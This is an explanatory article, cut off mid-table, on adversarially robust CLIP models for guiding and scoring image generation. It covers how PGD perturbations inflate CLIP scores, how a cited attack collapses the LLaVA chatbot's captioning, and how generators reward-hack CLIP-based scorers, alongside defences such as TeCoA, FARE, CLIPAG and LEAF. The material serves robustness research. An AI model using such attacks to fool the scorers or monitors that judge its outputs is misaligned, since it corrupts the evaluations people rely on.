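# Adversarially robust CLIP models for guiding and scoring image generation

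## What is a CLIP score, and why can an image generator fool it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network from OpenAI that scores how closely an image matches a piece of text. Since its release in 2021, people who build image generators have used this score to steer images towards a prompt during generation and to grade them afterwards. Both uses assume that a higher score means a better match. This is mostly true for ordinary photographs and captions, but often false for images that an optimisation procedure has adjusted to raise the score. The adjustment can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have responded by fine-tuning CLIP on such images, which produces a "robust" CLIP. Whether a robust CLIP works better for guiding or scoring image generation depends a good deal on how the original score works and how it fails.

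### Two encoders and a cosine

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (an "embedding"), and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained the two together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted the weights so that the true pairs had similar vectors and the billion or so false pairings did not.

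"Similar" here means a small angle. For an image x and a text t, with image encoder φ and text encoder ψ, the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

score(x, t) = cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) = φ(x)·ψ(t) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖ψ(t)‖)

The cosine can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, never observed a negative value and rarely saw one much above 0.4, so they proposed multiplying it by 2.5 to fill the range from 0 to 1. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that some papers report the unscaled score, around 0.3, and others the rescaled score, around 0.75. CLIP also comes in several sizes, each with its own embedding space, so scores can be safely compared across papers only when both the scale and the model version match.

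Zero-shot classification uses the same cosine to classify images without training on the target dataset. It embeds a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class whose embedding is closest to the image's. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories. This matched the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

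Hessel and colleagues proposed the score for grading captions, and it did that well. On one set of expert ratings, its rank correlation with human judgment was 51.2 (100 is perfect agreement), compared with 44.9 for SPICE, an established metric that needs human-written reference captions. Captioning varies the text, which consists of discrete words, while the image stays fixed. Image generation instead keeps the text fixed and varies the image, a grid of many thousands of continuous pixel values. For each value, CLIP supplies a gradient, which gives the direction to nudge that value to raise the score. CLIP's training did not require low scores for strange images that match no caption anyone would write.

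Even without any such nudging, the score is a weak predictor of which generated image people like. In *Human Preference Score* (2023), CLIP's choice between images from two generators matched a person's choice 56.8% of the time, while two people agreed 63.5% of the time. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) tested a large CLIP model on the choices of real users. The model scored 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 68.0% for human annotators. Random guessing scores above 50% because ties earn partial credit. Some of the gap between CLIP and people is unsurprising, since preference depends on both beauty and faithfulness to the prompt, and CLIP's training only concerns faithfulness.

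### How hard each use pushes on the score

In this field, a scorer is any model whose output is used to rank, filter, evaluate or reward generated images. Its flaws matter more when the process using it searches harder for high scores.

Grading finished images involves the least search. A researcher generates a batch, averages the scores and reports the result. The scores don't influence the images unless the researcher also uses them to choose the generator's settings. OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), tuned each generator's sampling settings this way, using a small predictor on top of CLIP as a proxy for human ratings of photorealism. A sweep over a few settings leaves little room to exploit the scorer, and human raters made the final comparison.

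Using CLIP to choose the best of n images optimizes the score more strongly. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared its own generator with samples from the first DALL-E, for which CLIP had picked the best of 256 candidates. This kind of selection is limited to images the generator would have produced anyway, so a faulty scorer can pick a mediocre image but cannot create a new kind of failure.

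Guidance removes that limit, because it uses the scorer's gradient to change the image while the generator is still producing it. Most of the work on this concerns diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, over perhaps 250 steps. At each step t the model gives a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image. CLIP guidance shifts that mean along the gradient of the match between the current image x_t and the caption c:

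μ̂ = μ + s·Σ·∇(φ(x_t)·ψ(c))

The guidance scale s sets the strength of the push. Nichol and colleagues trained CLIP models on noisy images for guidance, because the partly denoised images in a diffusion run look unlike anything in ordinary CLIP's training data.

Classifier-free guidance reaches for the same effect with no outside scorer. During training the caption is sometimes blank (20% of the time in GLIDE's fine-tuning), so that one network can predict the noise ε both with the caption and without it. Sampling then exaggerates the difference:

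ε̂ = ε(no caption) + s·(ε(caption) − ε(no caption))

When s is above 1, the image moves further towards the caption than the model's plain prediction would take it. This guidance doesn't use gradients from a separate network, so the generator has no such network to fool.

Fine-tuning the generator with the CLIP score as its reward optimizes for the score most strongly. Over many updates, the generator's weights change to make high-scoring images more likely, and the generator can learn to exploit any systematic flaw in the scorer. This is usually called reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

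Most people now use reward models trained on human ratings rather than plain CLIP, but most of the common ones are built on CLIP. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates how attractive an image looks and ignores the prompt, consists of a few layers on top of frozen CLIP embeddings, according to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025). PickScore is a large CLIP model that Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned on 583,747 comparisons by users of a public web application. Training models the probability that a user prefers image 1 to image 2 as e^s₁/(e^s₁ + e^s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the images' scores, and adjusts both encoders to fit the recorded choices. It took 4,000 steps and less than an hour on eight GPUs. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), or HPSv2, is trained in nearly the same way, also for 4,000 steps, but updates only the later layers of each encoder.

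The fine-tuning does help. When Kirstain and colleagues generated several candidates per prompt and used different scorers to choose among them, raters preferred PickScore's choice over plain CLIP's in 71.3% of cases. But a short run on pairs of ordinary generated images does not train the network to be stable under tiny optimised changes, so these models probably inherit CLIP's weakness. *HPSv3* (2025) criticises the dependence on CLIP for a different reason, arguing that its features are too coarse to capture what users want. ImageReward is a partial exception, since *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) describes it as built on BLIP, another image-text network. A careful researcher who optimises against one scorer checks the result with another that played no part in the optimisation, but that check is less informative when both descend from CLIP.

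One common metric has nothing to do with CLIP. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an older image classifier called Inception, and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each set:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

A lower FID is better. FID describes whole sets of images, so it can't score a single image, and it doesn't take the prompts into account. It can also disagree with human preferences. Kirstain and colleagues had people compare images from nine generators on 100 everyday captions, and the ranking by FID correlated at −0.900 with the human ranking, while PickScore's correlated at 0.917. Part of the reason is that strong classifier-free guidance worsens FID, yet people tend to like the results. A rise in CLIP score without a worse FID is therefore weaker evidence of a better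 image than it may seem.

### Many small changes that add up

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, found by optimisation, that alters a model's output but not what a person sees. Researchers mostly define "small" in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change in each pixel value to a radius ε. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 4/255 allows each value to shift by up to four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the total Euclidean length of the change, √(Σδᵢ²), where δᵢ is the change in each value, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. Radii under the two norms are on very different scales. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) points out that for an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 corresponds to a typical change of only about 1/255 per value.

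Why changes of this size can matter is easiest to see in a scorer far simpler than CLIP. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the argument for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, which is the sum of wᵢδᵢ over all inputs. If each δᵢ may be at most ε in size, the best choice is to move every value by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total gain is

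ε·Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001. Then ‖w‖₁ is about 150.5, and with ε = 4/255 the score can rise by 150.5 × 0.0157, or about 2.36. Each input adds less than 0.00002 on average, and no pixel changes visibly. The gain is large because there are so many inputs. With weights of the same size, a 64 × 64 image would gain only 0.19.

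Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If each value moves up or down by 4/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.006 (assuming all weights are equal in size). The optimised perturbation shifts it nearly 400 times as far. A scorer can therefore be stable under camera noise and still fail under an optimised change no larger than that noise. Gradients are also much more dangerous than selection, because one gradient step finds a pattern that nobody would find by sampling noise and keeping the best result.

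The linear case only shows how the effect arises, since CLIP is not linear and a cosine cannot rise by 2.36. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen. In support, they showed that a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient made a range of networks misclassify most of their test images. Their clearest demonstration used a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though at a radius of 0.25, which is large enough to see.

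In a curved function the gradient changes as the image moves, so a single step is not the best attack. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

x_new = Π(x_old + α·sign(∇L))

where L is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, α is a step size smaller than the radius, and Π is the projection, which clips any pixel that has strayed outside the allowed range back to its edge. To inflate a CLIP score one puts the score itself in place of L. PGD can only find a local peak, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the peaks it found were all of nearly the same height. They took this as a sign that a model which withstands PGD would withstand other gradient-based attacks as well, and they proposed training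 on PGD's output, which is the idea behind robust CLIP.

Standard CLIP has essentially no resistance to these attacks. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP as its image encoder. LLaVA's score on a captioning benchmark fell from 115.5 to 4.0 at a radius of 2/255, half the radius in the worked example.

Guided diffusion and PGD both repeatedly add a multiple of a scorer's gradient to the image, but they constrain the image differently. PGD keeps it within a fixed distance of a starting picture. A diffusion run has no starting picture, and its only constraint is the model's denoising, which draws the image back towards things that look like its training data. A scorer's resistance to PGD within a small radius is therefore related to its resistance to a generator, but neither guarantees the other.

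### Early signs in image generation

Artists and researchers ran into the problem within months of CLIP's release. Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *CLIPDraw*, made drawings without a generator. Their program scattered coloured curves at random on a white canvas, rendered the canvas as pixels, measured its CLIP score against a prompt, and moved the curves along the gradient. A typical run used 256 curves and 250 steps. To get usable drawings, they had to score several copies of the canvas at once, each with a random crop and shift of perspective. They warned that without this precaution such methods often yield "adversarial images that fulfill the numerical objective but are unrecognizable to humans". Their own runs without it scored high but looked like nonsense.

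The evidence consists of example pictures, with no ratings from independent viewers. Still, the failure is notable because it appeared even with curves, which the program could not use to set individual pixels. The random copies presumably help because cropping and tilting usually destroys a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions.

Frans and colleagues also noticed that some drawings scored well in a different way, by including written words from the prompt. The drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" had letters resembling "Yeti" in a corner. CLIP's training allows this shortcut. The letters are visible, so they are not an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense, and making the score stable under invisible changes would not obviously prevent it.

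GLIDE, at the end of the same year, brought the first comparison with human judges. Nichol and colleagues had a diffusion model of 3.5 billion parameters and could guide it either with their noise-trained CLIP or with classifier-free guidance. They turned up the strength of each and plotted the automatic metrics against one another. Classifier-free guidance came out ahead, or nearly so, on the trade-offs between fidelity and diversity. On the plot of CLIP score against FID the order reversed, and CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much further. The researchers suspected that it was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that did the grading. So they asked people, who saw two images at a time and picked the more photorealistic one or the one that better fitted the caption. Each method ran at the guidance scale that had done best in an earlier round of human ratings. The results,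 as Elo ratings of the kind chess players have, were these:

| Method | Match to caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

The ratings imply that people would favour classifier-free guidance over CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for photorealism and 62% of the time for the match to the caption. The second result is the bigger problem for CLIP guidance, because a CLIP score is supposed to measure how well an image matches its caption.

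CLIP's gradients did help. Judges would prefer CLIP guidance to no guidance in about 69% of comparisons on how well the image matched the caption, but the score overstated the improvement. This disagreement between the metric and the judges is consistent with adversarial patterns being the cause, but it doesn't rule out some broader quirk that the two CLIP models shared.

Nichol and colleagues guided generation with a large CLIP model that they had trained on noisy images, then scored the results with a smaller one that OpenAI had released publicly. Their explanation requires that patterns that fooled the first model also fooled the second. This is plausible because Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, and half of the guiding model's training data came from the dataset behind the public CLIP. The GLIDE result is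 probably an early case in which the held-out scorer was not independent enough of the guiding model.

Classifier-free guidance has since become the usual way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt. Users in *Pick-a-Pic* compared Stable Diffusion images generated with it at various strengths. Models descended from CLIP are still used to score images and as rewards. For example, *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on speeding up image generators, includes PickScore, HPSv2 and the CLIP-based aesthetic score among its measures of quality.

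## How is CLIP made adversarially robust?

Robust CLIP models are a product of adversarial training, the method that Mądry and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. Take a network f with weights θ, and a loss L that is high when the network's answer for an image x is far from the correct answer y. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where the sum runs over the training images. The inner maximum is an attack. For each image, it picks the perturbation δ inside the radius ε that does the current network the most harm. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the attacked images instead of the originals.

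In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images with the weights fixed, then takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Because this changes the weights, PGD has to start again on the next batch, which makes training slow. Ten PGD steps need ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, so training takes roughly eleven times as much compute per image.

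Choosing L is easy for a classifier because it has a fixed list of answers. CLIP doesn't, so its trainers must decide what the embedding of a perturbed image should stay close to. The methods below differ mainly in that choice, which also determines which CLIP scores the training protects.

### TeCoA: the right class name

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, used the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They called the method TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Let z be the perturbed image, t_k the sentence for class k (such as "A photo of a goldfish"), and t_y the sentence for the correct class. The loss is the usual cross-entropy of a classifier, with CLIP's cosines as the class scores:

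L_TeCoA = −log( e^{cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))} / Σ_k e^{cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k))} )

A training step goes like this:

1. The text encoder, which stays frozen, supplies the embeddings of the 1,000 class sentences. These never change, so they need computing only once.
2. PGD perturbs each image in a batch to raise the loss. For a goldfish, this means lowering the cosine with the goldfish sentence and raising the cosines with its rivals.
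3. The optimiser adjusts the image encoder so that the perturbed goldfish lands nearer to the goldfish sentence and further from the other 999.

The review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains why the loss has to include the text. Ordinary adversarial training teaches an image encoder to classify attacked images but does nothing to keep it aligned with the text encoder, and zero-shot classification depends on that alignment.

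The original TeCoA model was a ViT-B/32, a fairly small image encoder that cuts the picture into 32-by-32-pixel squares. Mao and colleagues trained it for ten passes over the data ("epochs"), with two PGD steps per image and a radius of 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues later retrained it for two epochs with ten PGD steps. Each image still received 20 attack steps in total, but the result was much better on ImageNet and slightly better on unattacked images from other datasets. Some later papers, including *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), use the revised settings when comparing their methods with TeCoA, so a model labelled "TeCoA" in a results table is often stronger than the one Mao and colleagues released.

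### FARE: the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues had two objections to TeCoA. One is that its training uses only ImageNet's class sentences. An update that helps with those 1,000 sentences can distort the image's similarity to any other text, and the loss does not measure that distortion.

The other objection is that TeCoA's loss doesn't constrain the length of the embeddings. The loss uses cosines, which depend only on a vector's direction, so multiplying each image's embedding by a different positive number leaves the loss unchanged. The lengths can therefore drift arbitrarily during fine-tuning. This is a problem for chatbots such as LLaVA, which use the embedding without rescaling it to a standard length.

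For guiding and scoring images, only the objection about texts matters much, because the CLIP score is a cosine and ignores length. That objection is serious because people prompt image generators with things like "a watercolour of two foxes sharing an umbrella", and a list of object categories covers very little of what such prompts describe.

The method that Schlarmann and colleagues proposed instead is FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which uses neither labels nor text. Its loss for an image x is

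L_FARE = max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

where φ_orig is a frozen copy of the original image encoder and φ is the encoder in training. In each step, the frozen copy first embeds the clean image, which gives a target. PGD then looks for a perturbed image z whose embedding under φ is as far from that target as possible. Finally the optimiser changes φ to bring the embedding of z back towards the target. The clean image itself also lies within the radius, so a low loss means that the clean embedding has stayed roughly where it was. In principle, a user can then swap the new encoder into any system built on the old one without retraining the rest.

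Schlarmann and colleagues computed the loss only on the encoder's class token, the output vector that CLIP uses for its score. Including the other outputs took more memory and brought no improvement. The exact form of the distance seems not to matter, since the ℓ1 norm did about as well as the squared ℓ2 norm. A learning rate ten times higher gave more robustness on ImageNet but lost more accuracy on unattacked images from other datasets, so they chose the lower rate.

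### What FARE guarantees, and how far the embeddings move

FARE does not mention text, so it may seem odd that it should preserve the match between images and text. Schlarmann and colleagues proved a bound that connects the two. For any image x and any text t,

|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_orig(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min(2/‖φ_orig(x)‖, 2/‖φ(x)‖) · ‖φ(x) − φ_orig(x)‖

If both image embeddings are rescaled to length 1, the change in the cosine is the dot product of a text vector of length 1 with the difference between the rescaled embeddings. This change cannot exceed the length of that difference, and the triangle inequality then completes the proof.

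Suppose an image's original embedding has length 20 and fine-tuning moves it by a distance of 1. Then its cosine with any text can change by at most (2/20) × 1 = 0.1, so a CLIP score of 0.30 stays between 0.20 and 0.40. TeCoA's loss is not designed to give a bound that holds for every possible caption. The proof also works with the embedding of an attacked image, φ(z), in place of φ(x). A small FARE loss therefore limits how much an attack within the radius can change the original CLIP score, whatever the prompt.

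Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far the embeddings move, using 500 images from ImageNet's validation set. They computed the squared distance from the original CLIP embedding, first on clean images and then under a 100-step attack at a radius of 4/255. In the table, superscripts give the training radius in units of 1/255, and the distances in brackets are square roots of the reported averages.

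| Image encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0 | 903.8 (30.1) |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 (15.4) | 301.9 (17.4) |
| FARE² | 32.7 (5.7) | 103.9 (10.2) |
| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 (17.1) | 335.0 (18.3) |
| FARE⁴ | 47.6 (6.9) | 81.9 (9.0) |

An attack on standard CLIP moves the embedding a long way, and fine-tuning with either TeCoA or FARE reduces this shift. But TeCoA also moves the embeddings of clean images far from the originals. Training FARE with the larger radius makes its embeddings more stable under attack but somewhat less faithful to the originals on clean images.

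The comparison is somewhat unfair to TeCoA because FARE is trained to reduce this same squared distance, on the same dataset. The distance also counts changes in embedding length, which TeCoA's loss doesn't constrain and which don't affect a CLIP score. Some of that 236.9 may therefore be harmless for scoring images, but we can't tell how much from the table.

The measured distances are also too large for the theorem to guarantee much. If the original embedding again has length 20, FARE²'s typical clean shift of 5.7 allows the cosine to change by up to 0.57, which is more than the range CLIP scores usually fall in. To lower this bound to 0.1, the embedding would need a length of about 114. The real change is probably far smaller for most captions, since the bound allows for a caption whose embedding points exactly along the shift. So the theorem is a good reason to choose FARE's loss, but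 testing the models is needed to show that FARE preserves CLIP's abilities.

### CLIPAG: the image's own caption

Ganz and Elad instead wanted a CLIP whose gradients with respect to the pixels show recognisable features of the text, because these would be more useful for making images. Earlier work had found such gradients in adversarially trained classifiers, so Ganz and Elad trained CLIP adversarially, and resistance to attack was mostly a means of getting such gradients.

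Their model, CLIPAG, learns from images with captions instead of class labels. The objective is

min_φ Σ max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1.5} L_sim(φ(x + δ), ψ(t))

where t is the caption of image x and L_sim is low when the two embeddings are similar. In each step, PGD takes five steps to make every image in the batch less similar to its own caption. The optimiser then updates the image encoder to pull each perturbed image back towards its caption. As in CLIP's original training, the other captions in the batch serve as wrong answers. The effective batch size was 40,960 pairs, so each image had tens of thousands of free-form captions to be distinguished from, where TeCoA has 999 class names.

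The general form of the objective trains both encoders, but Ganz and Elad froze the text encoder, which halves the number of weights to update and gives the image encoder a stable target. They worried about catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while it learns new ones. CLIP's original training used hundreds of GPUs and they had eight, so they could not have repaired the damage that a large change to the weights might do.

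Ganz and Elad chose a small radius for the same reason. Standard CLIP is so vulnerable that resisting strong attacks might require a big change to its weights, and in ordinary classifiers even a small radius had been enough to produce meaningful gradients. They also tried an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 in a shorter run. It led to images with a similar character, though they found the ℓ2 version's more pleasing.

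CLIPAG's training data combines three collections of captioned images (SBU, CC3M and CC12M) with a 4% sample of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. This partly answers the objection that TeCoA fits only ImageNet's texts. But CLIPAG's loss has no term that keeps the encoder's embeddings close to the original ones, so FARE's guarantee does not apply to it.

### Comparing the radii and the costs

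TeCoA and FARE state their radius in the ℓ∞ norm and CLIPAG in the ℓ2 norm. To convert, imagine a perturbation that uses its whole ℓ∞ allowance, shifting each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by exactly ε. Its Euclidean length is

√(150,528 · ε²) ≈ 388ε

For ε = 4/255 this comes to about 6.1.

| Method | Training images | PGD steps | Radius | ℓ2 length of a full perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
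| TeCoA, original | ImageNet with labels | 2 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 1.5 |
| TeCoA, retrained | ImageNet with labels | 10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 or 4/255 | 3.0 or 6.1 |
| FARE | ImageNet without labels | 10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 or 4/255 | 3.0 or 6.1 |
| CLIPAG | Web images with captions | 5 | ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.5 |

By this measure, CLIPAG was trained on perturbations about a quarter as long as those used for FARE⁴. But two limits that allow perturbations of equal length can still allow different attacks. Under an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in one 32 × 32 square and change each value there by about 7/255, which the ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 forbids. Robustness under one norm is therefore only a rough guide to robustness under the other.

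All of these distances are small compared with the distances between different pictures. Two images whose matching values all differ by a quarter of the brightness range are about 97 apart, 16 times the length of a full 4/255 perturbation. A generator that starts from noise presumably travels distances closer to that, and these objectives don't constrain the encoder so far from a training image.

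Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that their two epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet take about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP originally, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Two epochs cover 2.56 million images, while CLIP's 32 epochs over 400 million pairs covered 12.8 billion. The fine-tuning therefore uses 0.02% as many images, but each image takes about eleven times as much compute.

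### LEAF: a robust text encoder

All three methods leave the text encoder as it was. This makes sense if the prompt is fixed and an optimiser can change only the image, but the text encoder has weaknesses of its own, and many image generators use it to read the prompt. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, adapted FARE to text with a method called LEAF. The loss is the same squared distance:

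max_{S′} ‖ψ(S′) − ψ_orig(S)‖²

Here S is a sentence, and S′ is any version of it within k edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Training used k = 1.

Text is discrete, so PGD does not apply directly. An existing character-level attack called Charmer finds damaging edits, but its stronger version took about 118 seconds per batch of 128 sentences. LEAF uses a faster search that picks 50 random positions in the sentence, tries a space at each, and keeps the position where this does the most harm. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most harmful one. This takes about 3 seconds per batch, and after one epoch of training, an encoder trained with LEAF was nearly as robust as one trained with Charmer.

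The search also has to avoid edits that change the meaning. Changing one letter turns "bear" into "beer", and a model should not give the same embedding to two sentences that differ in this way. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore rejected edits that created new English words. Without this rule, the text encoder still became more robust, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. The loss was much smaller with the rule.

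Training each text encoder took 80,000 captions, 30 epochs and a single GPU. Pairing the LEAF text encoder with a FARE image encoder raised accuracy under a one-character attack from 44.5% to about 63% on AG-News, a test of sorting news items into four topics, which CLIP does by comparing each item with one picture per topic. In image search, when two characters of a query were changed to make it resemble an unrelated sentence, standard CLIP ranked the right image first 30.7% of the time, and the version with both encoders robust did so 40.2% of the time. On unaltered queries, the rates were 49.1% and 48.7%.

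Abad Rocamora and colleagues then put the new text encoders into two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, without retraining the rest of either system. The attack changed a few characters of a caption to move its embedding as far as possible from the original. The generator made an image from the altered caption, and a separate standard CLIP model scored that image against the original caption. SDXL's CLIP scores were clearly higher with the robust encoders when the caption had one or more edits. In the five examples shown with two edits, the original SDXL produced a completely different picture twice. The robust version stayed recognisably close in all five, with some errors such as a wrong number of objects.

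Standard CLIP is a more defensible judge here than in the GLIDE comparison, because the images were not optimised against a scorer. However, the result only concerns typing errors, so it gives no reason to expect better images from a correctly typed prompt, or a scorer that is harder to fool by changing an image's pixels. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained the image and text encoders separately and did not test an attack on both at once.

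### Later ways of holding on to the original model

Most of the newer fine-tuning methods combine a TeCoA-style loss with a way of keeping the model close to the original CLIP. PMG-AFT, for example, adds a term that keeps the model's predicted class probabilities close to the pre-trained model's, whereas FARE preserves the embedding itself. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) presents TGA-ZSR, which works on the model's attention, meaning the parts of the image that matter most for a given text. The paper reports far higher robust accuracy than FARE but slightly lower clean accuracy.

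Such rankings depend heavily on the training setup. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* notes that TGA-ZSR's original experiments used Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 images at 64 × 64 pixels) and that the same settings do worse on full ImageNet. *AGFT* (2026), which proposes fine-tuning guided by image-text alignment, had to choose a new learning rate for PMG-AFT for a similar reason.

The most recent of these papers, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), limits how far the image representation may drift, and sets the limit for each image based on how the original text encoder responds locally. The paper also describes AdvFLYP, which fine-tunes on web images with their captions, as CLIPAG does, while matching both the embeddings and the predictions of the original model. Of the two methods, AdvFLYP looks better suited to scoring generated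 images, because it trains on varied captions and keeps its embeddings close to the original ones. But the stated goal of this line of work is zero-shot classification under attack, and good results there may not transfer to image generation.

### Adversarial training from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) doubt that a short fine-tuning run is enough. They suspect that TeCoA and FARE overfit to ImageNet, which is much smaller and less varied than CLIP's original training data, citing large accuracy losses on other datasets. They instead use adversarial training during pre-training to produce ΔCLIP. This training applies CLIP's contrastive loss to images that PGD has perturbed to make the model pair them with the wrong captions.

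The data was DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion image-text pairs, with the original captions and machine-written ones in equal shares. Wang and colleagues first trained a text encoder on clean data and then froze it. They also added a captioning loss, which in early experiments had improved both clean accuracy and robustness. To keep the cost manageable, they did most of the training on small images with few PGD steps:

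| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | ℓ∞ radius | Images seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

That is over 2,000 times as many images as FARE used, and training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The last stage is also much harsher than anything in the fine-tuning methods. At that image size, a full perturbation of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 18.

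ΔCLIP did much better than TeCoA and FARE under attack, on ImageNet and on nearly all the other datasets. Some of this lead may come from model size, image resolution or better data. ΔCLIP uses a ViT-H/14 encoder and 336-pixel images, while the TeCoA and FARE models used the smaller ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels and started from OpenAI's weights. Wang and colleagues' overfitting hypothesis is plausible, but testing it would require a fine-tuned model of the same size, built on the same data.

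## How much zero-shot accuracy does robust CLIP give up?

Training CLIP to resist attacks usually makes it worse at labelling ordinary images. The standard measure is zero-shot accuracy across a range of datasets, both on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and on images attacked within a stated radius (robust accuracy). Schlarmann and colleagues' 2024 comparison is dated but still the natural starting point, because it runs the same tests on TeCoA and FARE with the same encoder.

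The encoder was ViT-L/14, the one LLaVA uses. Clean accuracy was measured on all the images of ImageNet's validation set and 13 other datasets, and robust accuracy on 1,000 images from each. The attacks were two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, each run for 100 iterations. One version raises the classifier's ordinary loss, and the other tries to make the classifier score particular wrong classes above the right one. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if it is still classified correctly under both attacks.

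| Image encoder | ImageNet, clean | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE² | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

All figures are percentages. The superscript is again the training radius in 255ths. The averages leave out ImageNet because all four robust models trained on its images.

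FARE² loses 6.1 points of clean accuracy and FARE⁴ loses 12.0, while the two TeCoA models lose 13.1 and 18.9. Doubling the training radius thus roughly doubles FARE's loss. Under attacks at 2/255, FARE⁴ is less than 3 points more accurate than FARE², which is too little to justify losing another 6 points of clean accuracy. Under attacks at 4/255, it is 12 points more accurate.

FARE⁴'s half-point lead over TeCoA⁴ at 4/255 means very little, because it comes from one dataset, PCAM. The task in PCAM is to tell whether a microscope image of tissue contains a tumour, and even standard CLIP gets only 52.0% right, barely better than chance. FARE⁴ scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, which suggests that it gives nearly the same answer whatever the image. Without PCAM, the two models average 31.0% and 30.9% at 4/255. FARE⁴ still leads at 2/255 (45.5% against 41.8%) and on clean images.

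### Where the losses fall

The averages hide a wide spread. These are clean accuracies from the same experiment:

| Dataset | What the model must tell apart | Standard CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE² | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | Ten everyday categories | 99.3 | 93.4 | 98.5 | 96.0 |
| CalTech | Common objects | 83.3 | 78.4 | 84.8 | 84.7 |
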